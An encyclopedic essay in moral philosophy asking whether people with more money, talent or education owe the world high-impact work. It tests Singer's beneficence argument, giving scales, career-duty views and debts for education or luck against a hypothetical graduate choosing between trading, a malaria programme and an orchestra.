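# Do people with more resources have a special obligation to do high-impact work?

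## What is being claimed, and the terms it uses

Whether people with more resources have a special obligation to do high-impact work is a question in moral philosophy. Resources here are anything that makes a person more able to help others, such as money, talent, education, health, security, free time and connections. High-impact work is paid or unpaid work that a person can expect to help others far more than most other work open to them would. Most people in the debate agree that it is good to choose such work, but they disagree about whether it is wrong for some people to choose something else.

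Suppose Mara is 24 and has a mathematics degree, no debt and a family that could support her if things went badly. She has job offers from a trading firm at $200,000 a year, a malaria programme at $60,000 and an orchestra at $45,000. All three are honest work, and she would most like to join the orchestra. If she went into trading and lived on what the malaria programme pays, she would have $140,000 a year before tax to give away, enough to pay two people to do the malaria job. Taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the pay is called earning to give. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2013) describes a similar dilemma for Sophie, a graduate who can work for a charity at $50,000 or earn $150,000 elsewhere and donate two thirds of it. MacAskill asked which job would do more good, but the question here is whether Mara would do anything wrong by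 joining the orchestra.

The idea that people with more have greater obligations is old. In the ESV Bible's *Luke 12:41–48*, a parable about a household manager ends with the line "Everyone to whom much was given, of him much will be required". In *The Gospel of Wealth* (1889), the steel magnate Andrew Carnegie told the rich to treat their surplus as money held in trust for the community. The philosopher Norman Care's 1984 article "Career Choice" addressed the choice of work itself, and MacAskill lists it among the few arguments that a non-altruistic career is impermissible. The career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, named after the length of a working life, began in Oxford in 2011. Popular books followed. In *Moral Ambition* (2025), the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman urged readers to stop wasting their talent. Benjamin Todd, a founder of 80,000 Hours, put its advice into a guide, *80,000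 Hours* (Penguin, 2026).

### Three claims in one

"People like Mara owe the world high-impact work" combines a claim about ability, a claim about work and a claim about impact. Several of the writers just named accept one and reject another.

The claim about ability is that people who can do more for others owe more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Principle of Beneficence in Applied Ethics* attributes a version of this claim to Immanuel Kant. On its account, he thought everyone has a duty to help others according to their means, but not an unlimited one, and he could not say in the abstract where the limit falls. Owing "more" could mean owing a larger amount or a larger proportion of income. Peter Singer, the philosopher best known for arguing from ability, has proposed donating about 10 per cent of income as a minimum. For Mara, that minimum would be $20,000 a year as a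 trader and $4,500 as a musician, which is more money from the higher salary but the same proportion. Others might think the proportion should rise with income.

Because the 10 per cent rule is based on what Mara actually earns, it also has the odd result that she can cut her duty by more than three quarters just by picking the orchestra. She couldn't do this if her duty were based on what she *could* earn. So anyone who thinks that duty depends on ability has some reason to consider her choice of job as well as how much money she has. This reason is not conclusive, since one might reply that people owe help out of what they have, not what they might have had.

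The claim about work is that people owe their labour as well as their money. Carnegie accepted only part of this claim. He thought the rich man "strictly bound as a matter of duty" to manage his surplus for the public good, and to do it himself while alive, which takes time and skill. But the duty applied to the surplus, not to the career that produced it. Carnegie praised rich men's sons who serve the community as "the very salt of the earth", but he did not say that the other sons were failing in a duty.

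The claim about work also doesn't depend on the claim about ability. Kovac (2007) took the ideal of shared-fate individualism from Care, which holds that human lives, present and future, are so closely tied together that scientists should, where possible, choose their research with the goal of serving others. Kovac offers this as a moral ideal, not a rule. The reasoning would apply equally to scientists from poor and rich families.

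The claim about impact is that people should choose work by its expected impact. Impact is the difference an action makes to how well others fare, compared with what would have happened otherwise. Expected impact is the sum of the possible impacts, each multiplied by its probability. A project with a one-in-ten chance of sparing 1,000 people a disease, and otherwise no effect, has the same expected impact as one that is certain to spare 100.

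A person can believe that Mara owes the world some useful work and still deny that she must rank her offers this way. Cholbi (2020) takes that position in *The Ethics of Choosing Careers and Jobs*. He rejects the view, which he calls "maximalist", that people must choose careers and jobs by what is best overall. He proposes instead a duty to do one's fair share, meaning what a person would have to contribute if everyone who ought to contribute did so. MacAskill, by contrast, ranks careers by the difference they make, but he says expressly that his paper is not about what anyone is obligated to do. Someone could therefore accept his whole argument and use it to rank Mara's options without concluding that she has a duty to follow the ranking.

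"High-impact" is also a weaker demand than "best". Mara could have several options that each do far more good than most of the work she might take, and a duty to do high-impact work would leave her free to pick among them. An objection to maximalism may therefore not apply to this weaker duty. It doesn't apply if the objection is to making Mara search for the single best job, but it probably does if the objection is to making her give up the orchestra.

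### Two senses of "special obligation"

In everyday speech, a special obligation is one that is stronger for some people than for others. In this sense, the claim is that everyone ought to help, and people with more resources ought to help more.

Philosophers usually mean something narrower. On the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations*, these are obligations that a person owes to some people and not to others, because of a relationship or something that happened between them. A promise is the standard example. The contrast is with natural duties, which everyone owes to everyone simply because they are persons. (Some writers keep the word "obligation" for what people take on voluntarily and use "duty" for the rest. Jeske (2019), in *Notes to Special Obligations*, thinks nothing rides on the choice of word, and the two can stand for each other.)

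The encyclopedia illustrates the contrast with an example. Suppose you are sitting in a bar and know that somebody has slipped poison into your neighbour's drink. You must warn her, and perhaps nobody else in the room must, because nobody else knows. This isn't a special obligation, though it looks like one, because anyone in your position who knew about the poison would have the same duty, simply because she is a person in danger. A promise to remind a friend that he has given up alcohol for Lent does create a special obligation, since a stranger who had the same information but had made no promise would have no duty to remind him.

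If Mara's duty comes from her ability to help, her degree and her family's support matter because they enable her to help people with malaria, just as sitting on the bar stool enabled you to reach the glass. The duty would be a general one that happens to demand a lot of her, so it would be special only in the everyday sense.

Mara may also have a separate duty that arises from how she came to have more. Taxpayers may have paid for her schooling, her parents certainly paid for a good deal, and her country may have grown rich partly at the expense of others. If any of this leaves her with a debt, the debt is special in the philosophers' sense, because someone with the same degree and bank balance but a different past would not have it.

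These two duties rest on different arguments, and different facts would defeat them. If Mara had got everything she has without anyone's help, the argument from history would fail, but the argument from ability would be just as strong. If she fell ill and could no longer work, her duty from ability would shrink to whatever she could still do, but her duty from history would remain even if she couldn't fulfil it.

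The duties also differ in who they are owed to. A duty based on ability is owed to anyone Mara could help, including a child with malaria in a country she has never visited, whereas a debt for her education is owed, if to anyone, to the people who provided it. Those people might be happy for her to give concerts in return. An argument from history therefore needs a further step before it supports working on the malaria programme, or any other high-impact work.

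Writers on the subject often mix the two. Cholbi suggests that fair shares are probably larger for people who have benefited from just social arrangements, whose lives have been happy and prosperous, or who have a wider range of professional opportunities. Opportunities affect what a person can do now, benefits from social arrangements are part of the person's history, and happiness and prosperity could count as either. Luke's verse is about what a servant has received and what others have entrusted to him, which is also history, though it is easy to read the verse as being about ability.

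If Mara was born with a gift for mathematics, it is unclear whether that luck is part of her history or only part of the position she is now in. Jeske notes that anyone who believes in special obligations needs an account of which relationships create them, and that this account must exclude merely being well placed to help. Without one, calling Mara lucky may mean only that she is able to help.

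The distinction matters most to people who doubt that there is any general duty to help strangers. Murphy (2020), in *Help and beneficence*, describes a minimal position on which helping is always praiseworthy, but people *must* help only those with whom they have some special relation. If that is right, Mara's ability to help strangers gives her no duty towards them, and only something in her history could. Murphy points out that this position has trouble explaining why a person must save a stranger's life when doing so would require almost no sacrifice.

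### Duty, imperfect duty, supererogation and reason

Mara picks the orchestra, and a friend tells her she should have gone to the malaria programme. "Should" could mean any of four things.

The friend may mean that Mara had a duty to take the malaria job. A duty is something it is wrong not to do, unless a strong enough reason excuses or permits not doing it. If Mara's father were dying and needed her close by, that would presumably be a strong enough reason. Much of the disagreement among philosophers is about whether a love of music is strong enough.

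Or the friend may mean an imperfect duty, one that leaves a person some choice about when, how and how much to fulfil it. The usual example is the duty of beneficence, the general duty to help others. If Mara has this kind of duty, she may join the orchestra as long as she also helps others in some way, such as by giving money, teaching at weekends or moving into public health at 35. Imperfect duties are not optional, though the name can suggest that they are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002), they are no less compelling than perfect duties, and differ only in how much they leave to personal choice.

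An act is supererogatory if it is good to do but not wrong to omit. J. O. Urmson, who revived the subject in 1958, gave the example of a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save other people's lives. No one could have told the soldier that it was his duty. Mara's case is less dramatic, but Cholbi reaches a similar verdict about a case like hers. A biochemist must choose between research she enjoys and a lobbying job that would help get a life-saving drug approved. Cholbi thinks taking the lobbying job would be admirable, but doubts that she is obligated to take it.

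The idea has a religious history that bears directly on people with resources. Catholic theologians separated precepts, which bind everyone, from counsels, which a person may decline without sin. One of their main texts was Jesus's advice in Matthew, "if thou wilt be perfect, go sell what thou hast". Thomas Aquinas held that counsels are addressed to the few who are able and inclined to follow them. So it is possible to call on able people to do more than others and still leave them free to refuse. Luther and Calvin rejected this, holding that no human being does even all that duty requires and that it is presumptuous to talk of going beyond it.

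The weakest claim the friend may be making is that there was a good reason to take the malaria job. A requiring reason counts towards an act being a duty, while a permitting reason only makes it acceptable not to do what would otherwise be a duty. The lives saved by the malaria programme look like a requiring reason. Mara's unhappiness away from music looks like a permitting one, since it hardly gives her a *duty* to play in an orchestra but may well make it acceptable for her to do so. Two people can agree on every fact about Mara's three jobs and still disagree about her duty, because they give her unhappiness different weights.

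The philosopher Bernard Gert would have rejected the argument at an earlier step. He held that moral rules forbid causing harm, and that helping people is a moral ideal rather than a duty, unless a person's role requires it. On his view, Mara has no duty to take the malaria job, but taking it would give her duties to help people.

Even if Mara does have a duty, it doesn't follow that anyone may enforce it. As the encyclopedia's entry on beneficence notes, failures to help rarely justify legal punishment, although some jurisdictions do punish people who fail to rescue a stranger. Someone can believe both that Mara acts wrongly in joining the orchestra and that a law forcing her out of it would be a much greater wrong. So the fact that nobody may make her leave doesn't show that she is morally free to stay. A state can collect money more easily than work. Carnegie wanted steep, graduated taxes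 on large estates, partly to push rich men to put their fortunes to public use while they were alive. A state could not collect Mara's work without forcing her to do it.

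## The case from ability: those who can help more must help more

Peter Singer wrote *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), the best-known argument for a duty based on ability, during a refugee crisis. By November 1971, poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had turned at least nine million people from East Bengal into refugees. Singer put the cost of keeping them alive for a year at £464 million, or about £50 each, and total donations so far at about £65 million. He argued that people in rich countries who could spare money for the refugees but kept it were doing something wrong, not just failing to be generous.

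### Singer's argument

The argument starts from the assumption that it is bad when people suffer or die because they lack food, shelter or medical care. Singer offered no defence of this and told anyone who disagreed to stop reading. He then added the principle that if we can prevent something bad "without thereby sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance", we ought to do it. The remaining premise is the factual claim that people in rich countries can prevent some of this suffering and death by giving money, without making a comparable sacrifice. So they ought to give, and to keep giving until the next gift would require them to sacrifice something of comparable importance.

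That is the strong version of the principle. In the weak version, which Singer called moderate, we ought to prevent something *very* bad whenever we can without sacrificing anything morally significant. Suppose Mara could pay for treatment that would save a stranger's life by selling the cello her grandmother left her. Under the strong version she must sell it, because losing a cello is not comparable to dying, but under the weak version she may keep it if losing it is morally significant.

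Singer illustrated the principle with a child drowning in a shallow pond. A passer-by ought to wade in, although it will muddy his clothes. Singer thought it made no moral difference whether the child was ten yards away or ten thousand miles away, or whether other people could also help. He considered the reply that if everyone in his position gave £5 the refugees would have enough, so he owed only £5. That would follow, he answered, if everyone else did give £5, but they don't. (Cholbi's fair-share duty depends on rejecting this answer.)

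Singer held the strong version. He offered the weak one to show that even people who reject the strong version would have to change how they live. In a later postscript, he conceded to the philosopher John Arthur that the weak version makes the duty too easy to avoid, since a person could treat even fashionable clothes as morally significant "without being obviously irrational".

### Why the rich owe more

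Neither version mentions wealth, so both apply to a billionaire and a cleaner alike. The billionaire owes more because he can prevent more harm and loses less by doing so. If £50 keeps a refugee alive for a year, somebody with £100 to spare could keep two people alive for that long, and somebody with £10,000 could keep 200 alive. The second person would probably also miss each £50 less.

How much less a richer person sacrifices by giving the same amount depends on how welfare rises with income. Economists often assume that welfare is the logarithm of income, so every doubling of income adds the same amount of welfare. On that assumption, if two people earn $200,000 and $20,000 and each gives away 10 per cent, the richer person loses ln(200,000) − ln(180,000) and the poorer person loses ln(20,000) − ln(18,000). Both differences equal ln(10/9), or about 0.105, so they make the same sacrifice,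 but the richer person gives $20,000 and the poorer person gives $2,000.

Extra money may matter even less to the rich than this. Suppose welfare is minus one divided by income, and two people earning $200,000 and $20,000 each give away a tenth of their income. The richer person loses 1/180,000 − 1/200,000 in welfare. The poorer person loses 1/18,000 − 1/20,000, which is ten times as much, despite giving a tenth as much money. To lose as much welfare as the poorer person, the richer person would have to give away about $105,000, more than half her income.

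The evidence doesn't settle which curve is right. The Effective Altruism Forum is a website for people trying to find the most effective ways to help others. A post there, *The Life You Can Save suggests people earning 40 to 80 k$/year*, defends a flat 10 per cent on the ground that life satisfaction rises roughly with the logarithm of GDP, though it also questions whether donating a tenth would reduce a donor's welfare at all. But a pattern in GDP is weak evidence about what happens to one person who gives up a tenth of her pay. Income is also a crude measure of how much a gift burdens the donor. One reader replied that someone with a degree, good health, a professional network and a supportive family can live cheaply far more easily than someone without them. Mara has at least two of those, so $45,000 would go further for her than for many people who earn the same.

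The strong version of Singer's test requires each person to keep giving until the next dollar would do as much good at home as it would for the poor, rather than requiring equal sacrifice. If welfare rises with the logarithm of income, an extra dollar is worth 200 times as much to someone living on $1,000 a year as to someone living on $200,000, and 20 times as much as to someone living on $20,000. Provided that each dollar arrives intact and there are always more people living on $1,000, both donors must keep giving until they too have about $1,000 left. The richer donor then gives away about $199,000 and the other about $19,000.

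Singer accepted that the strong version would bring donors close to the material circumstances of a Bengali refugee. In practice, most people would have to stop well before that, since a trader living on $1,000 a year would soon be unable to do her job and would have nothing more to give.

### Singer's giving scale

Singer recommends a much lower standard to the public. *The Life You Can Save* (revised 2019) proposes roughly 5 per cent of income for financially comfortable people, less for those below that level and considerably more for the very rich. Singer admits that this falls far short of what his argument requires, but he distinguishes what he ought to do himself from what he should advocate. He thinks he should advocate the standard that will raise the most money, and a standard that hardly anyone follows won't raise much. He would also praise and blame people by the public standard,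 so Mara could deserve praise for following the scale even if she hasn't done everything she ought to do.

The scale works like an income tax. People with incomes of at least $40,000 give 1 per cent of the first $81,000, 5 per cent of the next $59,000, 10 per cent of the next $180,000 and 15 per cent of the next $160,000. The rate keeps rising, reaching 50 per cent on income over $53 million.

| Annual income | Suggested gift | Share of income |
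|---|---|---|
| $45,000 (Mara in the orchestra) | $450 | 1% |
| $60,000 (Mara at the malaria programme) | $600 | 1% |
| $200,000 (Mara at the trading firm) | $9,760 | 4.9% |
| $1,000,000 | $149,760 | 15% |
| $10,000,000 | $2,349,760 | 23.5% |

Singer sets no amount for people earning less than $40,000, including the person on $20,000 in the arithmetic above, but suggests they start with something, however small. He calculates that if the upper half of American taxpayers followed the scale, they would give $604 billion a year, with $556 billion coming from the top tenth.

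Singer first set a single rate for each income band, with 10 per cent of the whole income due from $140,000. He then noticed that somebody whose pay rose from $139,000 to $140,000 would end up with less to live on. Applying each rate only to the income within its band solves that problem, but it also cuts the suggested gift on $200,000 from $20,000 to $9,760, much less than the flat tenth that Singer has proposed elsewhere as a minimum. Under the corrected scale, the suggested gift doesn't reach a tenth of total income until somebody earns about $502,000.

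The charity that Singer founded, also named The Life You Can Save, put the scale into an online calculator, and a reader of the forum post who tested it got the same $9,760. The charity's co-chief executive said in the same discussion that it had since removed the pledge from its site's menus, leaving it available by direct link. On its *Take the Pledge* page, the charity describes its suggested amounts as having "a barely noticeable impact on your standard of living". Anyone who thinks people must make a noticeable sacrifice to save lives should therefore regard the scale as too low.

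Singer's scale fits the second welfare curve better than the logarithmic one because its percentages rise with income. On the logarithmic curve, a flat rate reduces everyone's welfare by the same amount. The scale also takes no account of wealth. Suppose one of Mara's orchestra colleagues has inherited $5 million and, for simplicity, has no income beyond his $45,000 salary. Under Singer's scale, he would give $450, the same as Mara. Giving What We Can invites people to pledge part of their income. Its *How do I decide which pledge to take* recommends that wealthy people give at least 1 per cent of their wealth if that is more than 10 per cent of their income. For Mara's colleague, 1 per cent would be $50,000.

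Like the flat 10 per cent rule, the scale lets Mara cut her suggested gift by choosing the orchestra over the trading firm. Under the scale, the cut is about 95 per cent.

### From money to work

The strong principle covers anything a person can do, including her work. Singer drew this conclusion in 1972. Critics of utilitarianism, the view that we ought to do whatever produces the most well-being overall, had complained that it would require everyone to work full time to increase happiness. Singer replied that his principle wouldn't require this in a world without preventable suffering. But he accepted that in the world as it was, people ought to be "working full time to relieve great suffering", and he thought this showed a fault in ordinary standards rather than in his argument.

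He went further in this than Thomas Aquinas, whom he quoted in support. Aquinas held that people owe the poor whatever goods they have beyond what they need, which is close to Carnegie's view of surplus wealth. Neither claim implies anything about what job to take.

Singer's argument doesn't require Mara to take the malaria job, since a trader who gives away most of her pay could also be said to work full time to relieve suffering. The strong principle does rule out the orchestra, unless Mara's playing, or what she would lose by giving it up, is comparable in importance to the suffering she could prevent elsewhere. A person doesn't need money to have this duty. Singer describes his friend Henry Spira, a merchant seaman and schoolteacher who never had much money but who campaigned against corrupt union bosses and persuaded cosmetics companies to look for alternatives to animal testing.

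In *From philanthropy to philanthropists*, the political philosopher Tom Parr explicitly extends the argument from giving money to choosing a career. He starts from Singer's principle and from Thomas Pogge's separate argument that people in rich countries owe compensation for harm, and he takes both to support a duty to reduce injustice and its harmful effects. He thinks it "fetishistic" to look only at donations when other means might achieve more, and he concludes that people should also be willing to choose careers that reduce injustice. He gives two reasons for thinking that such careers can do more than donations alone.

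Parr's first reason for counting work as well as gifts is that competent work adds to what gifts achieve. Someone who donates to international development and also works in it does more than someone who only donates, if both give the same amount. But the person who does the work often can't give as much. On $60,000 a year, Mara could not come close to donating the $140,000 she could give as a trader. Parr treats it as an open factual question whether people do more good in medicine and development or in highly paid jobs that let them donate more. So his first reason shows that it would be arbitrary to ignore work, but not that direct work is better than earning to give.

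His other reason is that work is visible to others, and many people will contribute only if they can see that others are contributing too. Parr borrows an example from Andrew Walton, in which Clive is willing to do his part for a good cause but Deborah will do hers only if she is sure that Clive is doing his. Clive can either donate money or mend broken playground rides. If he donates, Deborah may not find out, or she may not regard money as a real contribution. If he mends the rides, she can see him doing it and is more likely to join in.

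But donors can make their gifts public too. Singer cites research by Shang and Croson on callers to American public radio stations, who gave more after hearing about others' large gifts, though only within limits. A career may also be a less convincing signal than Parr supposes. If Clive mended playground rides for a living, Deborah might conclude that he liked the work or needed the wages. Publicity therefore gives Mara a reason to be open about whatever she contributes, but only sometimes a reason to contribute through her job.

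The demands of Parr's duty depend on which version of Singer's principle he is using. Parr quotes the strong version, but he later says it requires people to bear only "less than significant costs", which is much closer to the weak one. With that limit, the principle would support a career duty for people who could switch to useful work without losing much, but not for Mara if leaving music would be a serious loss. Parr also allows a fairly wide range of careers to satisfy the duty, as part of his answer to the objection that it is too demanding.

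Norman Care was less accommodating. He claimed that in the world as it is, service to others comes before self-realization, meaning developing one's talents and becoming the person one hopes to be, in choosing a career. The phrase "as it is" makes the claim conditional, like Singer's conclusion about full-time work, because self-realization might come first in a world with little unmet need. Taken literally, though, Care's ranking is stricter than Singer's strong principle. It would require Mara to accept a large loss of self-realization even for a small gain in service, whereas Singer would let her refuse if her loss was comparable to the harm she could prevent.

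Care knew how much he was asking people to give up. In a passage that Cholbi quotes, he wrote that "one may be, in important part, one's career". Cholbi starts from the same idea but thinks people should largely choose their own careers, because careers shape who they are and who they become. The idea implies that giving up a career can be a great loss, but it doesn't settle the two philosophers' disagreement about whether such a loss releases a person from the duty to help.

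### The Position to Benefit principle

Some philosophers have looked for a principle that covers careers without requiring large sacrifices. In *You Oughta Know*, Bruno-Niño and Werner (2019) propose one called Position to Benefit. Under this principle, a person has a prima facie duty to get into a position to do others a great deal of good, or to spare them serious harm, if she can do so without acting wrongly or becoming much worse off overall. A prima facie duty holds unless a weightier moral consideration defeats it. Her "position" includes her knowledge and skills as well as her location.

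They build on the philosopher Vanessa Carbonell's idea that expertise can create obligations. In Carbonell's example, Peggy is a college professor who wrote her doctoral thesis on rival tribes in Waziristan. The US State Department asks her to spend a year advising it on peacemaking there. Nobody else has quite the same expertise, and although she would prefer to teach, she feels obligated to go.

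Bruno-Niño and Werner extend the idea to skills people don't yet have. Jill receives a letter telling her that Ben has swallowed a slow poison, that his heart will stop this evening and that she must not contact anyone about it. She knows where he is having dinner. If she knows how to perform CPR, she ought to go to the restaurant. If she doesn't, but could learn from a reliable website in a few hours, she ought to learn and then go. The example counts against the view that people owe help only out of what they already have. In the second case, Jill has no relevant skill that morning, but few people would think this excuses her. If she must acquire an ability she could easily get, it is hard to see why Mara's duty should depend only on the salary she ends up with.

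The principle works mainly as a tie-breaker between careers. If two careers would be equally good for a person, and only one would let her do others a great deal of good, she ought to take that one. She ought to take it even if it would be slightly worse for her. The philosophers don't say how large a loss still counts as small.

This duty applies only when the sacrifice is small, so it is much weaker than the one in Singer's strong version, under which Mara would have to accept a large loss to prevent a much larger one. She also needn't look for the career that does the most good, and other moral considerations can defeat the duty. It is less clear that the duty is weaker than the one in Singer's weak version. Bruno-Niño and Werner present their principle as less demanding because it creates only a prima facie duty. Yet it can require a small sacrifice of well-being, which Singer's weak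 version could let someone refuse if they regard even a small loss of well-being as morally significant.

Their principle still places more duties on people with more resources, because the same choice is a smaller sacrifice for them. A graduate with debts may be unable to take a lower salary without hardship, but Mara has no debts. The duty also weakens as a person's preference for other work grows stronger. Mara has no duty to take the malaria job if she loves the orchestra, because leaving it would be a large sacrifice, but she does have one if she would be about as happy in either job. Bruno-Niño and Werner accept a similar result in the case of John, who watches hours of television he doesn't enjoy. He could spend the time learning a language that would help people in his community, but he can also escape the duty by doing home repairs that would make him better off.

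### From a pond to forty years

Pulling a child out of a pond takes a few minutes, whereas a career lasts about forty years and affects where a person lives, who her friends are and what she becomes good at. A principle that seems right about the pond may not be right about a career.

Suffering is equally bad in every case, so that premise still holds. The premise about what a person can prevent is harder to apply. The bystanders in Singer's version of the pond do nothing, but if Mara turns down the malaria job, the programme will probably hire someone else. Singer accepted that a person's duty can shrink when others will help. So Mara should count only the harm that would happen if she didn't take the job, which may be much less than all the harm her work prevents. The principle still applies to her, but it may require less.

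The harder problem is how to count the sacrifice. Cholbi imagines that Gina, his biochemist, takes the lobbying job, helps get the life-saving drug approved and then hopes to return to research. But another promising drug may then need a lobbyist, and then another. If saving lives was a strong enough reason to take the first job, it seems strong enough each time. Gina might never go back to the laboratory, even though no single decision required her to give up research for good.

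One response is to add up everything a person has given over time, as the philosopher Brad Hooker does. In *The Life You Can Save*, Singer describes Hooker's view that people must help those in greater need even when their sacrifices add up to a significant loss, but needn't go beyond that point. Gina's earlier years of lobbying would therefore count in her favour. Under Singer's strong version, she must compare what she would lose from now on with what she could prevent from now on, however much she has already done.

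Adding up Mara's sacrifices doesn't by itself defeat the strong version, because the benefits add up too. Suppose that each year at the malaria programme she would save one life that nobody else would have saved. Over a forty-year career, she would be choosing between forty lives and her vocation, which is no easier to decide in favour of the orchestra than a choice between one life and one year of music. Under the weak version, adding up the sacrifices does change the answer. A year away from the orchestra may not be a morally significant loss, but most people would think that forty years away is, and a loss of that kind is enough to release her from the obligation.

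This matters because the pond supports the weak version at least as well as the strong one. Muddy clothes aren't morally significant, so the example doesn't show whether a person must give up something that is. Singer defends the strong version by appealing to impartiality, which he thinks rules out giving our own interests extra weight simply because they are ours. He grants that society may normally work better if each person is mainly responsible for running their own life, but he thinks the need to save people from starving to death overrides this. Someone who believes we are entitled to give our own lives some extra weight can agree with him about the pond but not about the career.

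A defender of the career duty can reply that Mara will work for about forty years whatever she decides. Her sacrifice is therefore only the difference between one working life and another, which for some people is small. A long commitment can also require little sacrifice. In another of Bruno-Niño and Werner's examples, Carrie can learn either golf or first aid. She would enjoy them equally and they would take the same time, but only first aid would let her help at an understaffed clinic. Bruno-Niño and Werner think she ought to choose first aid, even though learning it would take far longer than a rescue.

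The defender can also point out that people choose careers in stages. Peggy owes the State Department at most a year, and Mara could take the malaria job for three years and then reconsider. This makes the first step easier to accept, but Gina's problem remains, since children will still be dying of malaria after three years. The defender may reply that a man who pulled a child out of a pond yesterday must still pull out the one drowning today. That seems right for two days, but many people would no longer be sure if there were a child in the pond every morning for forty years and going in meant giving up the work he loved.

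The length of a career doesn't refute the argument from ability, but it changes which premise a defender needs. If Mara would be nearly as happy at the malaria programme, the weak version may be enough to show that she should go. If leaving the orchestra would take away much of what makes her life worth living, only something like the strong version could require her to leave, and a defender would have to persuade her that she has no special reason to favour her own life.

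## The case from talent, education and luck: those who were given more owe more

The argument from ability depends only on what Mara can do now. She may also owe something because of her past, whether for her schooling, for a talent she did nothing to earn or for injustices that benefited her country. Some would add that a talent like hers shouldn't go to waste. These debts would differ in size, in whom she owed and in whether she had to meet them through her work.

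### Repaying an education

The emigration of doctors and nurses from poor countries is a good test of the idea that people owe a debt for their education, because the public pays for expensive training that benefits people elsewhere. Blake and Brock (2016), in *Justice, Fairness, and the Brain Drain*, give figures from the early 2000s. Ghana trained 250 new nurses in 2000 and lost 500 to emigration. Malawi lost 75 nurses, or 12 per cent of its total, to the United Kingdom in 2002. For every 50,000 people, Malawi had one doctor and Japan had about 105.

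Brock (2016), in *Responsibilities In An Unjust World*, argues that a poor country may ask the skilled workers it trains to serve for about a year in an area that lacks them, or to pay extra tax for a limited period after they emigrate. She attaches many conditions. The government must make credible efforts to protect human rights and must have invested properly in the training. The country must be badly short of the workers' skills and must lose more from emigration than it gains. Students must also have known the terms and signed a contract before they started. Brock compares the year of service to jury duty, which interrupts people's plans so that others can have a fair trial. She doesn't ask for heroism, and thinks a doctor who chose to stay in Syria in 2016 was going far beyond basic moral duty.

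The size of this debt is hard to determine. Kollar (2016), in *The Distinction Between Taxation and Public Service in the Debate on Emigration*, finds several grounds for it in the book that Brock wrote with Blake, including a fair return on public investment, loyalty to fellow citizens and responsibility for the harm that a shortage of skills causes. These grounds imply different amounts. If a nurse's training cost $30,000, a fair return might be that sum with interest. But Kollar points out that poor countries train doctors in the expectation that they will treat patients throughout their working lives, and meeting that expectation would take thirty or forty years. Brock's single year matches neither figure because it reflects her judgement about how much a country can reasonably ask. People could also meet the debt with money instead of work, since Brock would let them buy themselves out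 of a service contract and thinks a tax is easier to justify than compulsory service.

Blake (2016), in *Ethics, Politics, and Emigration*, doubts that paying for someone's education gives anybody a claim on how she uses it. He discusses the hero of the novel *Stoner*, whose parents send him to college so that he can improve the family farm, but who becomes an English professor instead. Blake thinks Stoner has an imperfect duty to take some account of other people's goals, and could fulfil it by helping on the farm, but does not wrong his parents by refusing. He adds that the comparison with emigrants may not hold if they leave devastation behind them. Carens (2016), in *Expanding the Brain Drain Debate*, had suggested that the verdict on Stoner might depend on whether he repaid the money or provided for his parents in some other way. This middle position is plausible, because parents who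 spend their savings on a son's training have some complaint if he then ignores them, but repaying the money would resolve much of it.

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick denied that receiving a benefit is enough to create a debt. The Mises Institute's *Nozick on Our Debt to Society* quotes his example, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), of a neighbourhood with 364 other adults. Some of them find a public address system and draw up a rota that assigns each person a day to play records, read the news and tell funny stories. After 138 days, your turn comes. You have benefited from the broadcasts, but Nozick thinks you don't have to give up your day for a scheme you never agreed to. He also thinks you would owe nothing to a stranger who pushed a good book into your hands and then asked for payment.

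Like the loudspeaker, Mara's primary schooling was something she didn't ask for, and at five or six she couldn't have refused it. Some philosophers reply to Nozick that consent is unnecessary when anyone can be presumed to want the benefit, as with public safety, and basic schooling may be in that category. University is different because Mara applied, but she can say that she accepted her place on the terms offered. Those terms probably covered fees and examinations, and nobody told her that studying mathematics there came with a duty to do useful work afterwards. Brock's contract would meet this objection, but the duty would then rest largely on the student's promise, and most graduates in rich countries have made no such promise.

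### Undeserved luck

Nobody paid for Mara's natural gift, so she has nobody to repay for it. But John Rawls thought that people with such gifts should not keep whatever they can earn from them. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he described natural abilities as the result of a lottery and proposed that a just society treat their distribution as a "collective asset". Päivänsalo (2016), in *Talents in the Service of Justice*, quotes Rawls's conclusion that the naturally advantaged "are not to gain merely because they are more gifted". Rawls allowed them to gain enough to cover the cost of their training, and to gain by using their gifts in ways that also help the less fortunate.

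Rawls was writing about a society's institutions, so his argument doesn't give Mara a reason to take the malaria job. He thought governments should arrange taxes and property so that the worst-off people do as well as possible. Under just rules, Mara could take any of her three offers and keep what was left after tax. The tax system would set how much she owed for being gifted, and her money would go to less fortunate members of her own society.

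The Oxford philosopher G. A. Cohen thought this let talented people off too lightly. He imagined a woman who could earn £20,000 a year as a gardener or work as a doctor, but who likes gardening so much more that she will practise medicine only for £50,000. Society seems to have three choices, all of them bad. It can pay her the £50,000 and give up equality, force her to practise medicine for less and take away her freedom, or let her garden and leave patients without a doctor.

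Cohen answered that a doctor who herself believed in equality would choose medicine without the extra money. Society could then have her services without giving up equality or freedom. Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude, the Scalpel or the Hoe* defends this by arguing that if you think you should help old ladies across the road, you don't lose any freedom when one needs help. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a moral duty to be a doctor would be a kind of compulsion. But it works only for people who already believe they have such a duty, so it doesn't show that the gardener has one.

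Fabre (2010), in *Distributive Justice and Freedom*, argues that egalitarians of Cohen's kind must accept that talented people morally ought to choose socially useful work for the sake of the less fortunate. Mackay (2015), in *Incentive Inequalities and Freedom of Occupational Choice*, defends Rawls's side against Cohen, arguing that people can justify incentive pay to their fellow citizens by appealing to their freedom to choose their occupations. Cohen made an exception for especially burdensome work, which he thought deserved extra pay. That exception could be large. Cohen assumed that talented people usually have more pleasant jobs than others, but Päivänsalo doubts that anyone can generalise about this, and someone who longs to work in a garden may find working in a hospital very hard to bear.

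Unlike the doctor, who wants an extra £30,000 for being useful, Mara wants to accept the lowest-paid of her three offers, so an egalitarian who cares only about equal incomes could not object to her joining the orchestra. Any objection must be that people with malaria would go without her help, and it takes a further argument to show that her luck makes her responsible for that.

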